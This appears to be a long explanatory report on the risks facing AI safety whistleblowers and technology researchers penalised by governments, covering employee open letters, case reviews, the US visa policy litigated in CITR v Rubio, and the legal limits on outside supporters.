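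The council also asked OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer about the company's dismissal of safety researchers, Dugan reported in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. Dwyer said she had not been involved and didn't know whether OpenAI had fired them for sharing information, but that the company had strong policies against retaliation. A hearing can force a company to send a witness, but the company can choose one who knows little about the dispute.

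Congress has also been much quicker to hold hearings than to pass laws. Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, but supporters of AI legislation still faced "an uphill battle" in early December, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

Coxon's finances drew public attention. At Stanford University on 9 November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked why he had kept his OpenAI shares. Coxon called them "blood money" but said, "I like money, bro." After days of ridicule online, he promised to give all the proceeds to AI safety organisations. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he also told Reich he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more influence by staying to work on safety.

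He spoke to reporters again on 19 November outside Anthropic's headquarters, after the listing that had made most of his former colleagues multimillionaires, as AFP's French report (2026) noted. He said he felt "fine" and planned to work for a non-profit, although AFP's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) said the media storm had taken a toll.

Few people who resign over AI safety get as much attention as Coxon did. *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic*, in the Uruguayan newspaper El Observador, lists 11 earlier departures with public warnings or criticism. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 after writing that the world was in danger, and Rosie Campbell left OpenAI in 2024 because she was increasingly uneasy about changes there. An employee who gives up her equity to warn the public is more likely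 to get an audience like theirs than one like Coxon's.

### Safety in numbers

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The signatory list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved on 28 July, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous.

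The letter protected its signatories mainly because there were so many of them. Suppose a company is prepared to punish five signatories, chosen at random, as an example. If ten people have signed, each has a 50 per cent chance of punishment. If 350 have signed, as at OpenAI by the evening of 28 July, the chance is 1.4 per cent. Dismissing everyone who signed would make the company's motive obvious, and OpenAI would lose about 3 per cent of its staff at once, including its chief scientist.

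A company would be more likely to target the organisers or the most outspoken signatories than to choose at random. Jasmine Wang, who coined the term "pacing", lost her job at OpenAI about two months after the letter appeared. OpenAI gave other reasons, and the timing alone doesn't show that they were false. But a shared letter doesn't protect employees against accusations about something else, such as their use of email.

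The share of staff who signed also varied greatly between companies. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reproduces a count in which 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's, though these percentages are rough because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI staff were conspicuously missing. Senior support probably explains much of the pattern. Anthropic's co-founders signed, so their employees had little reason to fear punishment for agreeing. At a company whose leaders oppose the message, the first ten signatories take a much greater risk, and the letter may never attract enough signatures to make signing safe.

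Anonymous signatures can help with this problem. If organisers check that signatories work at the company, early signatories can add to the total without making their names public, and others can sign openly once the total is high. About 24 per cent of the signatories in July were anonymous, compared with about half in February, when staff were opposing a possible contract that their employers were negotiating. Employees may have felt safer signing the July letter, though the two letters also drew on different companies. Organisers have to keep the anonymous names secret from employers and courts, which may be hard for a group of volunteers.

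### Six people who spoke up

In March 2026 AIWI published a review of six named whistleblowers at AI and technology companies. AIWI found more than 70 cases in its search and has so far published these six, along with 16 cases in which insiders spoke to journalists anonymously.

| Person and company | Concern | Pressure came from | What changed afterwards | The person's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
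| Timnit Gebru, Google | Blocked research on language models | Colleagues, academics, members of Congress | New rules on departures; reorganised research teams | Lost her job; founded a research institute |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Reckless development and silence agreements | Press, other insiders | OpenAI dropped its threat to vested equity | Had resigned; leads a research non-profit |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Harmful products | Press, legislators | More scrutiny from regulators | Had left; founded a non-profit |
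| Jack Poulson, Google | A censored search engine for China | Colleagues, press | Google ended the project | Had resigned; founded a non-profit |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Unsafe practices and driver assistance | Regulators, press | Recall of two million vehicles | Won two cases; unemployed |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | Violent and sexual images from an image generator | Press, regulators | Some safety features updated | Still works at Microsoft |

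AIWI found that three of the six had legal support. It could not establish whether Gebru, Jones or Poulson had any, and it says the true figure is probably higher. All six received public support, such as media coverage, open letters or help from colleagues.

AIWI counts public scrutiny as an "impact" on the company, so when it says every case had some impact, that could include a company that received a week of bad press and changed nothing. The table also shows that an employee can infer little about her own prospects from a change in policy. Three of the six had chosen to leave, so there was no job to restore. Jones kept his job, which might mean that publicity protected him or that Microsoft didn't want to dismiss him anyway. None of those who were pushed out returned to the company.

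AIWI has weaker evidence when it credits individuals with new laws. It says that Haugen's testimony "directly shaped" the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. But she made her disclosures in autumn 2021, after the European Commission had proposed the EU act in December 2020 and the British government had published a draft of its own in May 2021. She may well have strengthened them or helped them pass. AIWI says in one place that Kokotajlo's case influenced California's SB 53 and in another that the direct link is unknown, which is the safer claim. OpenAI's retreat over equity is better evidence that public attention works, because critics attacked a specific provision, OpenAI withdrew it almost immediately and no other explanation is nearly as convincing.

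AIWI did not ask the companies for their side, and it invited the whistleblowers to check and endorse their own stories, though not all replied. It also wants the review to encourage insiders who are thinking of coming forward. It does acknowledge that the lasting effects of the changes are uncertain.

### Whistleblowers in other industries

There are too few known AI cases for reliable statistics. Beri and Baker studied 30 well-known whistleblowers from 15 industries, including intelligence, energy and finance, most of whom faced retaliation. Four received death threats, three of whom worked for private companies. Only four sought anonymity, and two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it.

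Beri and Baker also cite a 2010 study of 26 people who reported drug companies. Half of them had stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia. The people in the study had a legal right to a share of any money the government recovered, which AI safety whistleblowers rarely have.

Relying on famous cases probably distorts the figures in two directions. Dismissals make good stories, so an employee whose manager thanked her and fixed the problem is less likely to appear on a list of notable whistleblowers, which probably overstates how common retaliation is. Warnings that nobody acted on are easy to forget, and leaving them out makes whistleblowing look more effective than it is. Beri and Baker's sample and AIWI's review both have this problem.

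The rates may also not apply to AI for other reasons. Thirteen of the 30 cases concerned government bodies, where leaking classified material can lead to prison. Most of the 30 involved wrongdoing under way, such as fraud, whereas AI researchers often warn about things that have not happened and may never happen. A frontier researcher has rare skills and can probably find another job more easily than a bank clerk. But Beri and Baker point out that AI is a small, close-knit industry where gossip spreads fast, and she may have far more unvested equity to lose. It isn't clear whether her overall odds are better or worse.

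### What publicity costs

Once an employee's name is public, she can't make it private, and strangers will examine her motives and finances as they did Coxon's. The public can sometimes learn about a danger without learning who reported it. In August 2025 a leaked document showed that Meta's internal rules allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta revised the rules and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, although nobody had publicly identified the source. AIWI counts more anonymous disclosures in a single year than named cases in nearly a decade. Anonymous sources lose some credibility because readers have to trust the journalist. Employers may also still trace these sources.

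Publicity can also make a settlement harder to reach. A company that settles with a former employee is often paying partly for her silence, so she has less to offer after she has told the whole story on television. Once reporters are watching, executives may also refuse a deal that looks like an admission of guilt. She may therefore have more leverage while publicity is still only a prospect. But threatening to reveal something unless the company pays is a crime in some circumstances, so she should leave the negotiating to her lawyer.

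Politicians and competitors may adopt a case for their own purposes. Wiblin notes that some members of the Trump administration are extremely hostile to Anthropic, and they could quote an Anthropic whistleblower without caring about AI safety. Progressive Democrats were the first in Congress to take up OpenAI's dismissal of the three researchers. If the public comes to see AI whistleblowers as allies of one party, Grassley's bill could lose supporters in the other.

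The public reaction to Suchir Balaji's death shows how far speculation can go beyond the evidence. Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in October 2024 that the company had broken copyright law in training its models. He died in San Francisco the following month, aged 26. The city's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, and the police found no evidence of foul play. His parents dispute the ruling. They commissioned a private autopsy and have called for a federal investigation. Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI and owned a competitor, publicly doubted that the death was a suicide, and many people online have since treated it as a murder.

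No official body has found that anyone else was involved, and the medical examiner's finding doesn't show that speaking out caused his death. People can support his family's request for more investigation without accusing anyone. Accusing people of murder without evidence is unfair to them, and it may convince frightened employees that reporting a safety problem could get them killed.

Colleagues who stay at the company face pressure from inside and outside. After Gebru's dismissal, a source told VentureBeat that Google employees from under-represented groups felt a "deep sense of fear" that others would file complaints against them if they pushed too hard. Outsiders may expect the same people to sign a petition or resign. Many have visas, families or unvested shares to consider, and some will disagree with the person who left. An employee who hasn't signed may be doing more good inside the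 company, as Coxon now suspects he might have done. Before starting a campaign in someone's name, supporters should ask her or her lawyer whether she wants one, because the campaign will be very hard to stop if she is close to a settlement.

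## Researchers penalised by governments

A government can penalise a researcher it doesn't employ by refusing them entry, deporting them or withholding public money. The clearest recent example in technology research is the visa policy the United States announced in May 2025 against foreigners it accuses of censoring Americans online. In 2026, one federal judge suspended the policy in a lawsuit brought by an association of researchers, while another judge ruled that she had no power to hear a second lawsuit over it, brought by a man the government wanted to deport.

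### The power to exclude and deport

American immigration law lets the Secretary of State keep foreigners out if the Secretary has reasonable grounds to believe that their entry or planned activities could have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences". Another provision lets the government deport foreigners already in the country, including permanent residents, on similar grounds.

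Congress built some protection for speech into both provisions. The secretary may not normally act because of beliefs, statements or associations that would be lawful in the United States. But he can do so if he personally determines that the person's presence would compromise a "compelling" foreign policy interest. He must then report the person's name and his reasons to four committees of Congress. The researcher may hear nothing until the decision is public, so her supporters might learn more from a sympathetic committee member than from the State Department.

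| Government action | Grounds it needs | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a visa | Foreign policy consequences, plus the secretary's personal decision if the reason is lawful speech | Courts, but rarely and with great deference |
| Cancelling a visa | Few limits; the secretary has broad discretion | A court only as part of a deportation case, and only if the cancellation is the sole ground for deportation |
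| Deporting a resident | The same as for refusing a visa | Immigration courts, then a federal appeals court after a final order |
| Adopting a general policy on such cases | It must comply with the Constitution and administrative law | A federal district court, if someone the policy harms can sue |

A researcher who thinks the government has punished her for her findings is unlikely to get a quick hearing on her own case, so her supporters may do better to challenge the policy behind the punishment.

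### From foreign officials to researchers

The policy initially targeted public officials. An internal State Department memo of May 2025 gave examples of censorship, including threatening to arrest people for posts on American platforms, fining the platforms and detaining their employees. The department first used the policy in July 2025, when it revoked the visas of a Brazilian Supreme Court justice, several of his colleagues and members of their families.

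In December the department went much further. According to the court's opinion in *CITR v Rubio*, a cable told consular officers to check the job histories, LinkedIn profiles and media appearances of applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. They were to look for work in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance or "trust and safety", the industry's name for protecting users from abuse. If they found any, they were to "pursue a finding" that the applicant was ineligible. The government has acknowledged the cable but never released it, so the public knows its wording only from press reports.

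On 5 December the European Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social media platform, about $140 million for breaking transparency rules. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. On 23 December he barred five Europeans from the United States and said he was ready to bar more. Only one of them, the former European commissioner Thierry Breton, had held public office. He had written to Musk in 2024 to warn him of penalties under European law. The others included Clare Melford, who runs the Global Disinformation Index, which had published risk ratings for news sites, and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who work for HateAid, a German non-profit that helps victims of online abuse.

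The fifth was Imran Ahmed, a British citizen and permanent US resident who leads the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). His organisation publishes research on hate and disinformation and urges advertisers and platforms to act on it. Rubio had decided four days earlier that Ahmed was deportable.

### The case against Ahmed

The government's reasons became public in February 2026, when a court released State Department memos. RealClearInvestigations' *Deporting Censorship* (2026), an article critical of Ahmed, quotes them at length. Under Secretary Sarah Rogers accused him of being "a key collaborator with the Biden administration" in pressing companies to censor US citizens. She also objected that his group campaigned for foreign regulation that affected Americans. Rubio pointed to leaked CCDH documents with plans to "kill Musk's Twitter" and "trigger EU and UK regulatory action".

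These documents suggest that CCDH wanted to damage a company as well as study it. But people in the United States may lawfully ask advertisers to leave a platform or ask a regulator, even a foreign one, to investigate it. Rubio therefore needed the statutory override for lawful speech, and he declared that Ahmed's case involved a compelling foreign policy interest. The memos don't appear to accuse Ahmed of a crime.

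Ahmed lives in New York with his wife and child, both US citizens. He sued on 24 December, and the next day Judge Vernon Broderick temporarily barred the government from detaining him. Ahmed argued that the government was using immigration law to punish his research and advocacy, in breach of his rights to free speech and due process (JURIST, *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed*, 2025).

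Judge Loretta Preska dismissed the activist's suit against his deportation on 8 September 2026 without deciding whether he was right. She wrote that he "very well may have valid causes of action" but that a recent appeals court ruling left her without jurisdiction over his constitutional claims (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). Her decision could allow the government to detain him, though she said she would leave the earlier restraining order in effect.

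Congress has barred district courts from hearing most claims by foreigners trying to prevent their own deportation. They must usually raise their objections in the immigration courts and then ask a federal appeals court to review the final order. In *Reno v. American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee* (1999), the Supreme Court applied one of these limits to people who said the government had singled them out for their political associations. A researcher in Ahmed's position may therefore have to go through the whole deportation process, possibly in detention, before a court decides whether the government could lawfully start it.

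### Why the coalition could sue

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (CITR) has about 500 individual and organisational members in 47 countries, including the groups that Ahmed and Melford lead. It was founded in 2022, after Meta told two New York University researchers to abandon a study of disinformation on its service. Chief Judge James Boasberg concluded that the limits on deportation cases didn't apply to CITR's case, because an organisation can't lose a visa or be deported and CITR hadn't asked the court to reverse a decision about any particular person.

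CITR still had to show that the policy had harmed it. The government argued that a few nervous members had simply chosen to stay at home. But the coalition had detailed evidence that the policy had disrupted its work:

- Foreign members refused to put their names to its report on the state of the field, and several asked it to remove them from its website.
- Members living in the United States stayed away from its 2025 summit in Berlin because they feared that border officials wouldn't let them back in.
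- It suspended its events in the United States, then planned two parallel summits for 2026 so that nobody would have to cross a border. The second one would cost tens of thousands of dollars.
- At the events that still took place, many members stopped signing in or keeping a shared record of their work.

This is unusually good evidence of a chilling effect, meaning silence among people who were not penalised but fear they could be. One foreign member, called Member A in the court papers, said under oath that they had stopped travelling abroad and now helped with advocacy only behind the scenes. Emma Briant, a British academic at the University of Notre Dame, said she had begun to censor her writing and public speaking. Both had an interest in the outcome, as did CITR's director, who supplied most of the details, though cancelled events and extra bills are easier to check than claims of fear.

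The extra costs also affected whether CITR could sue. An organisation can't create a right to sue by spending money on a campaign against a policy it dislikes, but Boasberg held that CITR's spending was different because it paid to keep existing work going.

### The First Amendment dispute

The government said the policy concerned conduct rather than speech and was aimed at foreigners who help foreign governments censor Americans. In its request to dismiss the case, which Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026) summarised in May, the government repeated this point and also argued that judges owe it great deference on immigration.

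CITR answered that the policy punished one side of a public debate. Foreigners who think platforms should remove more falsehoods could lose their visas because of their work, while those who think platforms should remove fewer have no similar reason to worry. Lawyers call this viewpoint discrimination, and American courts almost never allow it. CITR also claimed that the policy interfered with its American members' right to hear from and work with foreign colleagues. This claim was useful because it didn't depend on what rights foreigners outside the country have.

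At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer said that someone with no link to a foreign government who merely argued for content moderation "has nothing to fear from this policy". That limit would have been reasonable, but it was hard to reconcile with the people Rubio had sanctioned. PolitiFact reported that CITR's lawyer denied the five had been working for foreign governments. When Boasberg pressed the government on this, its lawyer said the complete records weren't available and it would be unfair to judge the policy by those five cases.

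Boasberg was not persuaded, since the government had itself announced the five as examples of the policy. He agreed that the government could act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress Americans' speech. He thought the Brazilian judge fitted that description and that Breton's was at most a closer case. But he found that the policy, as the government had applied it since December, covered a great deal of ordinary research and advocacy. On 14 July 2026 he concluded that it probably violated the First Amendment, even under a standard that defers to the government.

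Boasberg's reasoning on viewpoint is convincing, but the evidence on how often the government used the policy improperly is thinner. CITR challenged the policy as a whole, so it had to show that the unconstitutional uses were substantial compared with the legitimate ones. Boasberg had a cable known from press reports and a handful of named cases, but no count of refused visas. An appeals court might want more evidence, or might give more weight to Rubio's individual decisions. But the government has the records and could have produced them if they showed that most refusals concerned foreign censors.

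### What the suspension covers

Boasberg suspended the policy instead of issuing an injunction ordering officials to stop applying it. CITR might have won nothing if it had needed an injunction, because Congress has forbidden lower courts to issue broad ones against the main deportation provisions. Three weeks before the ruling, the federal appeals court in Washington had held that this ban doesn't apply to a temporary suspension of an agency's policy. A suspension also helps researchers who don't belong to the coalition, even though the Supreme Court restricted nationwide injunctions in 2025.

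The ruling does not give anyone a visa or cancel the decision against Ahmed. Boasberg said he was not deciding whether the government could exclude or deport any particular person. Officials may still act on other grounds, and a researcher may find it hard to tell whether those grounds are the real reason for a refusal. CITR had also asked him to bar the government from retaliating against people who took part in the lawsuit or using information from it against them. Boasberg called the fear understandable but found the request too broad.

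According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the coalition, the policy was still suspended in late November 2026 and the coalition was waiting for a decision on its request to clarify the order. Foreign researchers in the United States have better protection than they had in the spring, but they should still talk to an immigration lawyer before they travel abroad.

### How far the policy concerns AI

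The policy is mainly about social media. Rubio didn't name any of the five for research on AI models, and no frontier safety researcher appears to have lost a visa under the policy. But social media research overlaps with AI research. CITR (2026) includes AI's effects on children among the subjects its members help the public understand, and the website that hosts CCDH's *We will not be silenced* (2026) lists AI as one of the organisation's main topics.

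The cable's wording could also have affected AI companies' own staff. A foreign engineer who prevents a chatbot from helping stalkers may well have "trust and safety" in her job title and may need an H-1B visa. Someone who tests whether a model can design a pathogen is less likely to match the list, though a consular officer could interpret the list's term "compliance" broadly.

The statutes do not mention social media. If a future administration decided that a foreign researcher's warnings about American AI were damaging its foreign policy, it could use the same powers against her. She would face the same obstacles in court as Ahmed.

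### Grants and investigations

Governments can also penalise research by withdrawing money. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, a major American funder of university research, said it would no longer support work intended to combat misinformation, and it cancelled hundreds of grants in this and other fields. An agency normally cancels a grant under the grant's own terms, and may say only that the project no longer fits its priorities, which it can do without finding any fault in the research.

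In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025), the Supreme Court indicated that claims over individual cancelled research grants probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly decides disputes about government money. But it left in place, for the time being, a district judge's ruling against the guidance behind the cancellations. Researchers may therefore have to challenge the policy in one court and pursue their money in another, and their staff may find other jobs in the meantime.

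A legislature can seriously harm researchers without formally deciding on their funding. In 2023 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university programme that studied disinformation, on the theory that its research was a form of censorship. The observatory also faced broad demands for documents and private lawsuits. It lost its funding and leadership and eventually wound down, without anyone having to prove that its research was wrong. The burden of responding may have done as much harm as the accusation, and a university has less reason than an individual researcher to keep fighting.

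### Controls on know-how

Governments sometimes restrict AI specialists because of what they know, rather than to punish them for what they have said or found. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities were reportedly worried that the travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the United States might detain them to gain leverage in negotiations.

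A travel restriction meant to protect technical secrets can still silence people. A researcher who can't attend a foreign conference has fewer chances to discuss a danger with colleagues elsewhere, and one who can't leave the country at all is much easier to punish later. But supporters need to know whether the authorities are trying to protect secrets or suppress dissent. If the authorities fear a leak, a public campaign that presents the researcher as a dissident could lead them to impose a harsher penalty.

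The American government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 involved a company rather than a researcher. After Anthropic refused Pentagon demands on autonomous weapons and surveillance, the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk, which under procurement law can exclude a supplier from defence work. Anthropic challenged the label in court, and employees of OpenAI and Google reportedly filed a brief supporting it. Most individual researchers could not pay for such a lawsuit. Still, the brief shows that staff at competing companies may help each other against a government, though they might find it harder to do so against their own employers.

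### What supporters can do

The most urgent need is often to keep someone out of detention. Ahmed's lawyers got an order preventing his detention within a day, on Christmas Day, and it was still in force more than eight months later when Preska dismissed his case. Meanwhile, he could live with his family and work on his defence. A researcher who might become a target should find an immigration lawyer in advance and give a relative the lawyer's number, since she may not be able to make many calls if she is detained.

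A membership organisation needs careful records to bring a test case against a whole policy, as CITR did. Its position will be much stronger if it has noted why each speaker withdrew, what a second venue cost and which projects it postponed than if it can only say its members are frightened. Members can also contribute statements, and Member A's evidence shows that a court may accept one from someone whose name is not public.

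People who aren't parties to a case can also file friend-of-the-court briefs, which give the judge information or arguments. Tech Policy Press' *Amicus Briefs Say Trump Immigration Policy Chills Researchers’ Speech*, by former externs of the institute that represents CITR, describes several in which outsiders argued that the government was using immigration powers to shape how people produce, moderate and study online speech. Such briefs can show a judge that the harm extends beyond one organisation. But Boasberg relied mainly on the government's own documents and on sworn statements from CITR and its members, so a researcher with first-hand experience may help more by giving evidence than by signing a brief.

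Foreign governments can protest, though this has achieved little in Ahmed's case. European governments objected to the December bans, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge blocks detention of UK activist over Trump entry ban* (2025), and the Labour MP Chi Onwurah accused the Trump administration of undermining the free speech it claimed to defend. Ahmed also had exceptional connections, having founded CCDH with Morgan McSweeney, who was chief of staff to the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, until February 2026. The administration still kept trying to deport him. His connections may have hurt him, because critics could present his work as foreign interference. Diplomacy is likely to do even less for a researcher without powerful friends, although her consulate can still help her find a lawyer and ask to visit her if she is detained.

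Scholars at Risk, an international network of universities, arranges temporary posts for academics who face threats at home, and the Council for At-Risk Academics does similar work from Britain. These programmes mainly help people with an academic career, so an engineer who has never published might struggle to qualify. Researchers who do get a post depend on a visa from another government and may have to move again after a year or two.

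Helping a penalised researcher is harder in a country without independent courts. CITR could sue the Secretary of State, obtain his department's memos and persuade a judge to suspend his policy. Where judges follow the government's wishes, a test case may only give the authorities a list of the researcher's supporters. Supporters then have to rely mostly on publicity and diplomacy, which depend on whether the government cares about its reputation or wants something from the protesting country. A post abroad may be the best remaining option, but the researcher has to take it up before the authorities stop her from leaving.

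## Legal limits on outside supporters

People who help a whistleblower or a penalised researcher can face a lawsuit, a court demand for their messages or, in rare cases, prosecution. American whistleblower statutes mainly protect the worker who reports, while European Union law also protects individuals who help with the report, called facilitators, from retaliation. Most ordinary support, such as signing a letter or writing to a senator, is lawful speech. The risk rises when a supporter asks for confidential material, makes a factual accusation or deals with someone under sanctions.

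### Inducing a breach of contract

If a campaigner persuades a safety researcher at a frontier developer in California to send him alarming test results despite her confidentiality agreement, the company can sue them both, even though he never signed anything. To win against him, it would have to prove that she had a valid contract, that he knew about it, that he meant to cause a breach or knew one was almost certain to follow, and that the breach harmed the company.

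A company that sues an outside supporter for inducing an employee to break a confidentiality agreement must show that the agreement is valid. It would have little prospect of winning if the supporter had only encouraged the employee to report suspected fraud to the SEC, because no agreement can forbid that. Encouraging a public disclosure is riskier. In 1995 the broadcaster CBS held back an interview with Jeffrey Wigand, a former tobacco executive bound by a confidentiality agreement, because its lawyers feared a claim for inducing him to break it. Even a company with many lawyers thus delayed a story about a danger to millions of people. CBS showed the interview in February 1996, after *The Wall Street Journal* had published his testimony in a lawsuit.

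### Receiving and soliciting secrets

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person can be liable for acquiring a secret if he knows or has reason to know that someone obtained it by improper means, which include breaking a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to break one. He can also be liable for publishing a secret he never asked for, if he had reason to know it came from someone who had a duty to keep it secret. A court can forbid further disclosure and award damages, which it may triple if he acted wilfully and maliciously. The federal immunity for confidential reports to officials and lawyers doesn't cover a disclosure to a campaigner.

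Criminal liability is narrower than civil liability. The main US federal offence of trade-secret theft requires an intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner, which a person who wants to warn the public rarely has. A supporter who helps an employee break into files she has no right to see may commit a separate computer crime.

The First Amendment offers some protection to people who publish what others obtained illegally. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), someone secretly recorded a phone call between two teachers' union officials during a pay dispute. Jack Yocum, who led a local taxpayers' group, found the recording in his mailbox and gave it to a radio host, who broadcast it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that neither man was liable, because they had taken no part in the interception and the call concerned a public issue. The Court treated Yocum, an activist, the same as the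 broadcaster.

The ruling's limits matter a good deal for AI. The Court expressly left open whether the same protection applies to trade secrets, and nobody in the case had asked for the recording. Two of the six justices in the majority also wrote separately to stress how unusual the facts were, including a recorded remark about blowing up people's front porches.

In *Democratic National Committee v. Russian Federation* (2019), a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim against WikiLeaks over stolen emails, holding that a publisher may request stolen documents from a source if it did not take part in the theft. He also rejected the party's trade-secret claims because the emails were of great public concern. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, and it involved documents that someone had already stolen, whereas the campaigner asked the researcher to commit the breach herself.

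The strength of a publisher's defence also depends on what they publish. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that a judge could constitutionally stop a man from posting secret code for unlocking DVDs, provided that the code was a trade secret and he had reason to know that someone had obtained it improperly. The court thought the code contributed nothing to public debate. A later court lifted the order because the code had spread too widely to remain secret. Under these rulings, someone who publishes a memo in which executives dismiss a danger would have a much stronger defence than someone who posts a model's weights. Test results fall in between, because the public has an interest in them but competitors might learn from them.

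### Defamation

A supporter who publicly accuses a company or a manager of something false may be liable for defamation. Opinions are generally safe, so a supporter can call a dismissal unjust or cowardly. But saying that a manager forged the evidence is a factual claim, and in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) the US Supreme Court held that adding "in my opinion" doesn't protect such a claim.

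What a person suing for defamation must prove depends on whether they are a public figure. A public figure must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, a rule that began with *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Sam Altman would almost certainly have to meet that standard. A little-known human resources manager might have to prove only that the speaker was careless. Public campaigns over dismissals often concern such managers because they carry out the dismissals.

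Repeating an accusation normally counts as making it, but federal law protects internet users who pass on material that someone else wrote. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied that protection to a woman who had reposted another person's article. The protection would not have covered anything she added in her own words.

### Early dismissal of suits over speech

A company can exhaust a small organisation with a weak lawsuit, because defending it for two years may cost more than the organisation has. Many US states therefore have laws against strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs), which let a defendant ask for early dismissal of a suit aimed at public speech. In California, the defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show that the claim has enough legal and factual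 support to succeed. Demands for evidence normally stop until the court rules on the request, and a defendant who wins dismissal recovers its legal fees.

X tested this law in 2023, when it sued CCDH, the group Imran Ahmed leads, over its reports on hate speech. X's claims included breach of contract and inducing a breach, and it sought millions of dollars for lost advertising. In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case, concluding that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed.

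Anti-SLAPP protection depends on where the company sues and what it claims. X also sued Media Matters, a progressive group that had reported on advertisements beside extremist posts, in a federal court in Texas. Federal courts there don't apply the state's anti-SLAPP law, and in August 2024 the judge refused to dismiss the case. Media Matters had laid off about a dozen staff that May, which it blamed on legal attacks. Even in California, the state's law doesn't cover federal claims, so an AI company that sued under the Defend Trade Secrets Act could avoid the early dismissal procedure for that claim.

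### Boycotts

In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began a boycott of white merchants to demand racial equality. Organisers posted watchers outside shops and read out the names of people who broke the boycott, and a few supporters committed violence. The merchants sued, and a state court held the boycotters liable for about $1.25 million in lost business. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court reversed the judgment. It held that the Constitution protects a peaceful boycott meant to bring about political and social change, even if it uses social pressure and causes heavy losses. Participants are liable only for damage caused by unlawful acts they committed, authorised or encouraged, and not merely for belonging to the same group as someone who broke the law.

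A call to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions until OpenAI explains its dismissals would fit this rule well. Google Walkout for Change's 2021 campaign, which urged conferences and universities to refuse Google's money, would probably fit it too.

Legal protection for boycotts weakens when the boycotters stand to profit. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers for poor defendants in Washington, D.C., refused new cases until the city raised their fees, and the Supreme Court treated this as illegal price-fixing. If rival AI companies agreed to stop supplying OpenAI, citing safety, competition authorities would closely examine what those companies gained.

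Unions face an additional limit. In *International Longshoremen's Association v. Allied International* (1982), dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan, and the Court held that they had illegally involved a neutral company in their dispute. A union at one AI company could therefore break the law if it told members to stop serving a customer to pressure a different company into reinstating a worker. A consumer group could legally organise much the same pressure.

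### Protest and harassment

Protesters may criticise named people in places where it embarrasses them. In *Organization for a Better Austin v. Keefe* (1971), a Chicago community group handed out leaflets accusing an estate agent of exploiting racial fears in the suburb where he lived, and the Supreme Court threw out a court order against the leafleting. But in *Frisby v. Schultz* (1988), which arose from protests outside a doctor's house, the Court upheld a town's ban on picketing focused on a single home. Supporters may therefore be free to leaflet an executive's neighbourhood but not to picket outside her home, if the town has such a ban.

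The First Amendment does not protect true threats. Since *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), prosecutors must show that the speaker at least recklessly disregarded the risk that his words would seem threatening. California courts can also order a person to keep away after a pattern of conduct that seriously alarms someone, serves no legitimate purpose and would cause a reasonable person substantial distress. Constitutionally protected speech does not count toward that pattern. One angry email to a manager is very unlikely to meet this test, but fifty sent to her private address might. If hundreds of strangers each send her one email, it may be that none of them has legally harassed her, though the effect on her would be much the same.

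### Who can keep a conversation confidential

Attorney-client privilege protects a whistleblower's conversations with her lawyer, and with any expert the lawyer needs, only if the purpose of the conversations is legal advice. It doesn't cover the underlying facts or a request for help in committing a crime, and she may lose it by bringing a friend whom the lawyer doesn't need.

Ordinary advocates have no such privilege. If the researcher describes her case to a campaigner, a former colleague or a donor, a court can normally make that person hand over the messages, even if he promised to keep them secret. Journalists in California have a strong right to protect their sources. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a state appeals court extended that right to websites that had published Apple's leaked product plans. An advocacy group that publishes investigations might claim the same right,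 but federal law gives less certain protection.

Advocates can also rely on freedom of association. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the NAACP's membership lists, because members whose names became known had lost jobs and faced violence. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the federal appeals court for California and other western states applied the principle to a campaign's internal messages. An organisation must first show that disclosure would probably deter people from taking part. The other side must then show that the information is highly relevant and not available by less intrusive means.

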